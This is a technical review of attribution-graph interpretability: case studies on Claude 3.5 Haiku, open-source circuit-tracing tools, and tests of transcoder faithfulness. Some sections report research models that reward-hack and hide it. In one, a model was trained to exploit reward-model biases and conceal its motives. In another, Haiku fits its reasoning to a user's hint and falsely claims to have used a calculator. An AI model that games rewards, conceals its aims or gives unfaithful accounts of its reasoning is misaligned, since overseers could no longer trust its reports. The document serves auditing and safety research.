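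They tested this path by multiplying the activations of five groups of features by −5, one group at a time. Before any intervention, "8" had a probability of 67%. In every experiment, another digit became the most probable, and features further along the path generally weakened as the graph predicted. In three of the five, the new digit was 4, the user's suggested answer. Perhaps the model copied the hint when it could no longer divide it by 5, but the experiments were not designed to test this.

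The researchers also changed the hint. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and confirmed the user's answer each time. In the square-root problem, it computed 0.8 and answered 4 whatever the hint. With some hints it wavered before answering, and in one response it agreed that its original calculation was incorrect, then arrived at 4 again.

Anyone who suspected that the hint mattered could have tested this by changing it, without access to the model's internals, and the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 already suggest division by 5. But the graph reveals the dependence in a single response, without a second version of the prompt. It also shows which features carry out the division, so researchers can intervene on them.

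Lindsey and colleagues describe these examples as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about the result before analyzing the prompts, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform in an audit where nobody knows what to look for. An auditor examining a long chain of thought would first have to decide which tokens to trace. The researchers leave open whether inaccurate reasoning has a common signature that an automatic detector could use. Their graphs also don't explain why Haiku used the hint, since this probably depends on where its attention heads attend.

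### A model with a concealed aim

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate model that scores responses in place of a human judge. A reward model can have biases, and a language model that learns to exploit them may get high scores for responses that people don't want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

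Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a study in which Oxford researchers had supposedly discovered odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The documents were ordinary text rather than conversations, and the model only learned to predict the next word, as in pretraining. The team then used examples and rewards to train it to act on some of the biases but not the others. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

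The model even began to act on biases its training had never rewarded and on new ones researchers described in the prompt. It had therefore learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models, as well as separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for this model, using text that included the invented documents but no conversations with an assistant. One of the transcoder's features represents the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it is active almost only where the invented study or its biases come up. But it was active on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers formatted as conversations with an assistant. Without this format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases is about poems.

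The team found five more features related to the biases. The examples that activated them most were harder to interpret, so the researchers relied partly on the words the features promote, such as words about voting, safe drinking water and calling 9-1-1. These features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations, but in at most 3% of the sentences without the format.

The researchers conclude that the model had tied the idea of reward-model biases to its role as the assistant. This explains where the model represents its aim, but not why it acts on that aim only in some conversations. The graphs suggest that this depends on the subject of the conversation. For example, after the model writes a poem, the bias features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding a closing remark. After a list of law schools, the bias features combine with features for law and promote phrases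 such as "remember" and "by the way".

The team suppressed the bias features in three conversations:

| User's request | Model's biased response | Rewarded in training? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | An extra verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Top law schools | Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
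| The best soup ingredient, in one word | "Chocolate" | Yes | given | replaced by "vegetables" |

The percentages for the law schools come from 50 sampled continuations. The first two rows are the strongest evidence for a general aim, because Marks and colleagues never trained the model to give these responses. The bias features must carry information from the documents into behavior that training never directly rewarded.

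In the soup example, the graph contains a path from the bias features to "chocolate", but stronger paths start from other features, such as those for herbs, that are also active in recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate. Training therefore seems to have produced a fixed habit of adding chocolate to recipes, which operates alongside the general aim. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, but this does not measure how much they normally contribute.

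Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the hidden goal was, how Marks and colleagues had trained it into the model and which biases to test, so the audit was not blind. They had also trained their transcoder on the documents that describe the biases, which made the main feature easy to label. Without those documents, they might have found only a feature that is active in every conversation and has no obvious subject. They ask whether the method could identify subtler goals that are described less directly in particular training documents.

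### How other methods fared

Marks and colleagues created the model to test auditors who would not know its aim. Two of the simplest auditing methods have the model write something other than an assistant's reply. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the original study as reporting that 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a text about the assistant's behavior. At the higher rate, an auditor would need only a few dozen samples to get some revealing ones, but would still have to recognize them.

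Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that took the same test. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and it identified the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were essential to these successes. The team had also used this test while developing the agent, and warns that the results may not be representative.

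Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using the same invented documents, and trained it to resist interrogation. It then almost never revealed its aim, even when the questioner knew the aim in advance, and both simple methods failed.

The researchers had more success with a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They added up how strongly each feature was active at the start of the assistant's replies and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it inserted a country's population, used unnecessary decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the invented documents. This partly answers the objection that a researcher needs a sparse autoencoder trained on the right text. But in the original Llama model, the feature responds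 to chemistry and other technical subjects as well as to machine learning, so its label would hardly have led an uninformed auditor to reward models. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

Interpretability tools have looked less useful on other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and the benchmark did not include attribution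 graphs.

The interpretability tools' weak results may be partly due to the agent using them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce useful evidence without improving an investigation, because the agent uses the tool too little, can't separate the evidence from noise or fails to turn it into a hypothesis. Even having the target model continue texts didn't help when the agent had to write those texts itself.

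The benchmark results also suggest that the concealed aim in Haiku may have been relatively easy to find. That version of Haiku learned about the biases from documents before it practiced acting on them, and in the benchmark, models that learned their behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models that were trained less strongly against confessing, but gave no such advantage on the models trained on conversations.

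### Discovery and confirmation

In the hidden-goal study, the researchers already knew the model's goal, but the graphs and features still revealed things they had not expected. The features for the goal were active in every conversation, not only where a bias applied. The separate paths to "chocolate" were another discovery about how the training had worked, as was the suppressed warning in the refusal study.

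Marks and colleagues had put the aim in the model, so its existence was already known. Haiku had no calculator, so its claim about one was obviously false from the response alone. For the backward reasoning, the researchers suspected that the hint mattered, and the graph confirmed this and supplied the intermediate steps. None of these studies started with an unfamiliar model and used a graph to find a problem that nobody suspected.

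Lindsey and colleagues claim that the main advantage of their method over simpler tools such as probes is that it suggests hypotheses. They believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgment because they did not register predictions in advance or make a blind comparison. They also warn that the method is very likely to miss important computation in a safety audit, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

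## How do the open-source tools work, and what can an outsider do with them?

On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers, Anthropic released software that computes attribution graphs for open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the library, circuit-tracer, to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program who were mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, built the web interface.

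The software works only on models with public weights, and the first release came with examples for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. That release did not include Claude's weights or the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic had trained on Claude. Anyone can browse the published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia, but outsiders can't compute new graphs for that model or repeat the interventions on it. They can only check whether similar mechanisms appear in open models.

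### One session, from prompt to intervention

A user can run the library from a Python notebook or the command line, or use it on Neuronpedia without writing code. In their paper on the library, Hanna and colleagues show how a session works by repeating the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B.

The user chooses a model and a set of transcoders, and the library combines them into a replacement model. Hanna and colleagues chose a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2.5 million features and entered the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

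By default, the library traces back from the most probable next tokens. A user can choose other targets, such as the difference between the logits of two tokens. Tracing from that difference helps explain why a model ranked one answer above another, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

The user then sets limits on the size of the graph and starts the computation. On Neuronpedia, a graph for Gemma 2 2B takes a few seconds, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025).

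The browser shows the pruned graph in the interface that Ameisen and colleagues built. Users can keep selected nodes in a separate panel, where they can combine similar features into a supernode and label it. The page's web address records these choices, so users can share an annotated circuit by sending a link.

Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features in this graph and a group of California features in the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland, and could then test both groups. To change a feature, the user specifies its layer, token position, number and new activation. The library returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations, so the user can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

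They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, which was presumably their value on the Oakland prompt. The probabilities they report are for a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Before the intervention, the top prediction was "Austin" at 44%. Afterwards it was "Sacramento" at 30%, ahead of "San" at 11% and "Austin" at 9%. The swap worked, but less cleanly than in Haiku, where "Sacramento" reached 97%.

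Users can also keep an intervention active while the model generates several tokens. Gemma 2 2B normally completes "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with Spanish text about him playing basketball in the NBA. With the Spanish features set to −2 times their normal value, it continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The intervention changed the language but not the sport, as in the experiments on Haiku.

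Neuronpedia added interventions in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates them on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas group made it answer "Albany". A user can also search for a feature that isn't in the graph and add it. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento".

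### What the settings trade away

The main settings determine how much of the graph the library computes and how much of it the user sees. The defaults below come from the documentation for version 0.5.0 of the library by Hanna and colleagues, which a contributor published from a separate copy of the project's code:

| Setting | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens to trace | enough to cover 95% of the probability, at most 10 | Explains more alternatives, but adds nodes |
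| Maximum number of feature nodes | 7,500 | Leaves fewer features untraced, but takes more time and memory |
| Batch size | 256 | Traces more nodes at once, but needs more GPU memory |
| Share of node influence to keep | 80% | Makes the graph more complete, but harder to read |
| Share of edge influence to keep | 98% | Keeps weaker connections, but adds clutter |

The library runs one backward pass per traced node, in batches. With the default settings, 7,500 features take about 30 batches. Limiting the number of traced features matters most for long prompts, because each token adds active features and the table of connections between them grows with the square of their number. For 100,000 features, a full table would have 10 billion entries and take up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry.

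Pruning comes after this computation, so a user can hide more of a crowded graph in the browser without recomputing it, but tracing more features requires a new run.

Transcoders also take up far more space than the models they are used to explain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so the decoder vectors of a CLT with 2.5 million features contain about 78 billion numbers, roughly 30 times as many as the model has parameters. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed, which saves memory but slows tracing. Users with more memory can keep more on the GPU and trace faster.

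Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Google Colab, an online notebook service, offers a free GPU with 15 gigabytes, enough to compute, view and test graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The team tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion.

### Which models people can trace

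The same documentation lists ready-made transcoders for five model families, either per-layer transcoders (PLTs) or CLTs:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | PLTs; CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | PLTs; a CLT |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion | PLTs |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | a CLT |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | PLTs |

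The largest model on the list has 27 billion parameters. Most of the larger models have only PLTs, which generally produce longer paths than CLTs.

The library originally supported only models that the interpretability package TransformerLens implements. Version 0.3.1 added a second option, nnsight, which works with any language model in the widely used Transformers library if the user supplies a short description of its layers. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced this in January, along with graphs for Gemma 3 on Neuronpedia, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The nnsight option is still experimental, and is slower and uses more memory than TransformerLens.

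A compatible model is useful only if someone has trained transcoders for it. Google DeepMind trained them for Gemma 3 in a project called Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, counting both transcoders and sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that wider transcoders allow a richer analysis, but suggests about 16,000 features per layer rather than 262,000 for circuit work, because the computing requirements can become very large, especially for the bigger models.

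Gemma Scope 2 covers both the pretrained models and the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. It should therefore be better for studying refusals, since Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. For Gemma 2 2B, the library's demonstration uses transcoders from the pretrained model to study the instruction-tuned one.

Neuronpedia supports fewer models than the library does. It began with Gemma 2 2B and added Qwen3-4B in August 2025. At first, it didn't support interventions on Qwen3-4B and limited prompts to 64 tokens, which left little room for the chain of thought the model can write before it answers. Researchers can also upload graphs from other models or programs and use the same interface.

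In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, using the OpenMOSS team's method. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain that these graphs also show which pairs of features caused an attention feature to attend from one token to another. In an ordinary graph, the attention patterns are fixed, so a user can't see this.

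The index of Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists no later post with circuit tracing in its title. More recent posts cover other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. The circuit tracer is still available on Neuronpedia.

Lindsey and colleagues report in the joint review that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, but that these small models tend to show less exciting behaviors and mechanisms than Haiku. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful chains of thought systematically, although case studies existed.

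### Training transcoders for another model

Anyone who wants to trace a model outside the list has to train transcoders first. Circuit-tracer has no training code, but several open-source libraries do. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released one called clt-training, designed for groups with few GPUs. The group also wrote Attribute, its own program for computing graphs.

Draye and colleagues used CLT-Forge, a library from March 2026, for their 17-hour run on Llama 3.2 1B. Their CLT has 65,536 features per layer and the model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT's decoders contain about 18 billion parameters, around 15 times as many as the model.

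Larger models quickly run into memory limits. The decoders are one reason, and the training algorithm, Adam, is another, because it keeps two running averages for every parameter. The joint review, in which researchers from five organizations compared eleven kinds of transcoder, recommends storing the parameters as 16-bit numbers and Adam's averages as 32-bit numbers. That comes to 10 bytes per parameter:

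$$2 + 4 + 4 = 10 \text{ bytes}$$

The decoders of the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B would need about 780 gigabytes this way, before counting gradients and activations, while a machine with eight H100 GPUs has 640. The team had some success using Adam without its momentum average, which would reduce the total to about 470 gigabytes. The work can also be split over several machines, but slow connections between them can severely reduce training speed.

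PLTs are easier to train because a group can train them one layer at a time. The joint review also tested "incremental" CLTs, which save memory by sharing the weights that write to a layer. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With an added skip connection, they performed about as well as full CLTs, but the researchers were still examining this result.

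The advice on skip connections differs from model to model. In the joint review, PLTs with skip connections had an overall advantage on Llama 3.2 1B but not on GPT-2. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement calls skip connections strictly beneficial and recommends the transcoders that have them.

A researcher can get a small graph either by training a very sparse transcoder or by training a less sparse one and pruning more. Lindsey and colleagues measured replacement scores for many combinations of sparsity and pruning and found that combining the two approaches works best. They estimate that the transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants in the final graph, or 100 to 200 per token for a graph with 20 per token.

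Even with trained transcoders, a user can't read a graph until they have collected example texts for every feature. To use the transcoders in circuit-tracer, they upload the weights, the examples and a file specifying where in the model each transcoder reads and writes.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to models that process images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* extends it to models that generate images. Tracing takes a lot of computation with images because they consist of many tokens. *DifFRACT* reports roughly 10,000 backward passes to find one feature's direct sources, which is more than circuit-tracer's default limit for an entire graph.

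### Automatic labels for features

Neuronpedia shows a short label for each feature, usually written by a language model. The older labeling method relied on the tokens that activate a feature most. This worked badly for output features, which are active just before the word they promote. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on various tokens that come right before the number 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled it "citation numbers".

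In June 2025, Lin introduced a method that also shows the labeling model which tokens follow the most active ones and which tokens the feature promotes. It labeled the same feature "say 8". Because it often works from lists of tokens instead of full passages, Lin warns that it may miss subtle patterns in longer texts. He had not found an example of this. He supports the method with individual cases and gives no score over many features.

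### Automatic grouping

Even with labels, a researcher can take one to two hours to group the features of one graph into supernodes. Two recent studies, both on Gemma 2 2B, try to automate this step.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, present a revised version of the 2025 probe-prompting study. The method tests each feature in the graph on a few additional prompts and groups features by how they respond. A language model writes these prompts, usually four or five, by changing the subject of the original prompt while keeping its sentence structure similar. Fixed rules then assign each feature to one of four roles:

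- It detects a particular word, such as "Texas".
- It detects a family of related words.
- It is active over much of the prompt and seems to represent a relationship.
- It is active on function words and promotes the word that comes next.

One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the additional prompts help. On the original prompt it is most active on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and most active on a "the" just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A user who disagrees with a label can see which threshold caused it and change the grouping.

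For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human annotation on Neuronpedia. But the human annotation used only 21 features, so the lower scores don't show that its groups were worse.

Interventions provide a better comparison. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one US state, amplified those for Texas and its capital, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the human ones. The human annotation covered only the Dallas graph, so the supernodes for the other states were automatic in both cases. The test therefore compares the two methods only on the Texas supernodes, where they performed similarly.

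Swaps using random feature sets of the same size never succeeded. When the team chose the most influential features regardless of their labels, at most 6 of 49 swaps succeeded. The automatic labels therefore contain useful information beyond a feature's influence in the graph.

Birardi and Paulo then tested swaps in both directions and on three other subjects:

| Question | Swaps tested | Successful |
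|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a painting's creator | 90 | 18.9% |

The labeled supernodes did better than both kinds of control on all four subjects. The team designed the method using only the state capitals, so the result for books is encouraging, but the method mostly failed on paintings.

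These success rates are also generous. A swap counted as successful if the first token of the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes, at many strengths if necessary, and kept the best result. For state capitals, using all the supernodes together worked best in only 15% of cases. The researchers ran a similar search for the controls, so the comparison is fair, but a user who tried a single intervention would succeed less often.

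The other study, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), used a simpler method. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, described each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then formed supernodes from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigned the remaining features to them and cleaned up the result. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

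The team compared its supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs from circuit-tracer. A language model first summarized each supernode in a description, then took two tests. In one, it had to pick out the only member of the supernode among ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick out the five texts that activate the supernode's features from a set of ten:

| Grouping | Correct features | Correct texts |
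|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic method's lead on the first test is weak evidence, because the method forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. Features with similar descriptions are easy to recognize as a group, but a human may group features because they have the same role in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. On the second test, which uses actual texts, the two methods are almost equal. Neither test measures whether the supernodes explain how the model arrived at its answer.

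Patel and colleagues also tested the method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the hidden middle step and half with a country. It produced a supernode for the middle step in 97 cases. In two others it missed features that were present, and in the remaining case the pruned graph had no features for the middle step. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. However, the instructions for GPT-5 mini use states and place names as examples, so this task may suit the method unusually well.

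For arithmetic, however, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation. GPT-5 mini is never given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features, although human researchers rely on all three.

Because the cost is low, researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing a behavior in advance. The team annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, had another model rate how interesting they were, and examined the top 10. They considered two worth presenting. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated river features before the model wrote "Fork", and the model then named the Flathead River.

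Patel and colleagues suggest that these features reflect planning. The graph alone can't show this, because the features might only help predict "Fork", a common word in river names. Testing Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning would require intervening on the river features.

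## Do the graphs describe the computation the model really performs?

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because researchers add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The graph can still misrepresent how the original model produced that output. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's steps match the original's. Researchers train transcoders to reconstruct accurately and sparsely but not to be faithful, so they have to test for faithfulness afterwards.

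### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose an MLP layer has two inputs and two outputs, and computes each output from one input:

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Suppose also that in the training text, the two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. A transcoder could then manage with a single feature that reads both inputs and writes its activation to both outputs:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \hat{y}_1 = \hat{y}_2 = z$$

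| Inputs | In the training text? | Layer's outputs | Transcoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | no | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 0 | no | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The reconstruction error on the training text is zero. Training would favor this solution over the correct one because it needs one active feature instead of two. When both inputs are 1, the error nodes would be zero and the completeness and replacement scores would be perfect. Yet the graph would contain a path from $x_1$ to $y_2$ that does not exist in the layer. A researcher could expose the mistake by setting $x_1$ to 0, because the layer would still output $y_2 = 1$ but the transcoder would predict 0.

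Trained transcoders can make this kind of mistake too, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated. His toy layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with two neurons per input:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

When he trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made 5% of the training examples copies of one data point, with the first three inputs at 1 and all others at 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to this point and produces the whole output for it by itself. The features for the three inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on this point. The layer treats the repeated point like any other, so the transcoder had memorized something that the model had not.

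This happened only when the data contained a repeated point and the training also rewarded sparsity. Both conditions hold for real transcoders, which are trained to be sparse on web text full of repeated passages such as licenses and legal notices. Language models also memorize some of these passages, so a feature that responds to one exact passage may be faithful or an artifact. Its examples look the same in either case. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

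He also points out that a transcoder can differ only so much from the model's computation, because it has to match the model's state after every layer using only one nonlinear step per layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list in memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to layer 10 without using anything that happened between layers 2 and 9.

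### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness on a larger scale than in their case studies. In one test, they took 20 prompts and switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time. They measured how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model, as a share of its normal activation, and compared this change with the influence that the graph assigned to the switched-off feature over the later one. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72 on average.

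This test avoids several weaknesses of the case studies. It covers every feature instead of selected groups, sets activations to zero rather than to negative values, and always uses the same range of layers, the feature's own layer and the next two. In three example graphs, few pairs of features had high influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

However, a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the graph predicts the size of an effect. Because influence has no sign, the team compared absolute values, so the test also doesn't show whether one feature raised or lowered the other. The pairs presumably include many with a direct edge between them, where agreement is close to automatic.

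The other test compares the two models as a whole. The researchers made the same small change to the residual stream at one token in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention patterns frozen in both. They then compared how the two models' activations changed at each later layer. The changes they made were random directions, the encoder vectors of features, and the effects of altering an earlier feature. They consider the last kind closest to what happens in normal operation.

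One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The two figures fit together, because two vectors of equal length at that angle have a normalized squared error of

$$2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

At this point the responses therefore seem to be about equally large and to differ mainly in direction.

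The match got steadily worse over further layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes diverged so much that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number that the stream is divided by, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed, so it lacks this dampening.

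Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but the sizes of their predicted effects diverged more from the real ones, and there were signs that the directions were slightly worse too. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee better faithfulness. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers.

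These figures come from the 18-layer research model. They suggest that a graph is fairly reliable about effects a few layers away but much less so about effects many layers away. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. Part of the explanation is surely that the case studies are a less demanding test. In them, the researchers change whole groups of features, check only whether other groups and the output move in the predicted direction, and report the layer range with the largest effect. A graph in principle predicts how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, and the interventions test very few of these predictions.

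### What a successful intervention leaves open

When attention is frozen, direct effects are nearly certain to match the graph, so only indirect effects test it. If we intervene on feature A in a chain from A to B to C to an output token, only the responses of C and the token are informative. Ameisen and colleagues note that B's response is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input.

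Constrained patching also blocks some of these knock-on effects. If B reads at layer 3 and the researchers patch layers 1 to 5, B can't pass its response on through the MLPs in layers 4 and 5.

The graph also leaves out effects on which words attention heads attend to, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. The experiment holds them fixed too, so a successful test shows only that the graph predicts the original model's behavior with its attention frozen. If suppressing "Texas" would also make a head attend to a different word, neither the graph nor the test would show it.

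Reporting the layer range with the largest effect is most misleading when the argument depends on the effect's size, for example when researchers call one path more important than another. Choosing the range in advance, as in the test with the 0.72 correlation, avoids this problem.

Pushing features past zero shows only that they can change the output, and an arbitrary push of the same strength might change it too. Random controls help rule this out. Birardi and Paulo's random swaps never produced the intended capital, so the features' content must matter, not only the strength of the push.

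### Do cross-layer transcoders skip real steps?

Ameisen and colleagues themselves raised the concern that CLTs have a different causal structure from the model. In their PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another from layer to layer. The CLT graph is shorter and does not show this reinforcement. It is unfaithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original model, but may be closer to the truth if the reinforcement is an artifact of the PLTs.

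*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that CLT training systematically rewards such omissions. The work began as a one-week research sprint, in which the team built a tiny network by hand so that every step was known. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and answers whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first of its two MLP layers makes the two comparisons:

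$$
\begin{aligned}
e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\
g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, the first layer gives $e = 1$ and $g = 1$, and the second gives $i = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0.

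The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT learned a feature that reads the results of the comparisons, which is the step the model really performs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features, and its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the comparison results and the final answer. Four others recognized cases where a pair did not differ.

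In a graph from this CLT, the inputs produce the answer directly, and the comparisons have no effect on it. But the network's answer depends entirely on the comparisons, so $i$ falls to 0 if a researcher removes $e$ and $g$ before they reach the second layer.

Interventions on the CLT's own features would not reveal the error. Suppressing the lookup feature removes the answer, as the graph predicts, but this would happen whether the network takes one step or two, because the same feature also supplies the comparisons. To find the missing step, a researcher would have to remove the comparisons alone, and would need some reason to suspect that they matter.

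### Why training favors the shortcut

The penalty for active features explains why a CLT would prefer such shortcuts. Anthropic's version depends on the joint norm of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally large vectors at $N$ layers, this norm is only $\sqrt{N}$ times that of a single vector, and the tanh function flattens the increase further. Suppose the input to the tanh is 1 for a feature that writes at one layer. Four such features, each writing at one layer, would cost

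$$4 \tanh(1) \approx 3.05$$

while one feature that writes at all four layers would cost

$$\tanh(\sqrt{4}) = \tanh(2) \approx 0.96$$

TopK ignores the decoders, so a feature that is already active in an early layer can write to additional layers without increasing the sparsity penalty. It can therefore produce output that would otherwise require features in later layers. The penalty is the same whether those layers merely repeat the same information, which is the case CLTs were designed for, or compute something new from it.

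Lookup tables do grow quickly as inputs are added. A version of the toy network with ten pairs of inputs would need 20 neurons for the comparisons and one to combine them, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations that give a yes. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be less feasible in real language models than in a network with 16 possible inputs.

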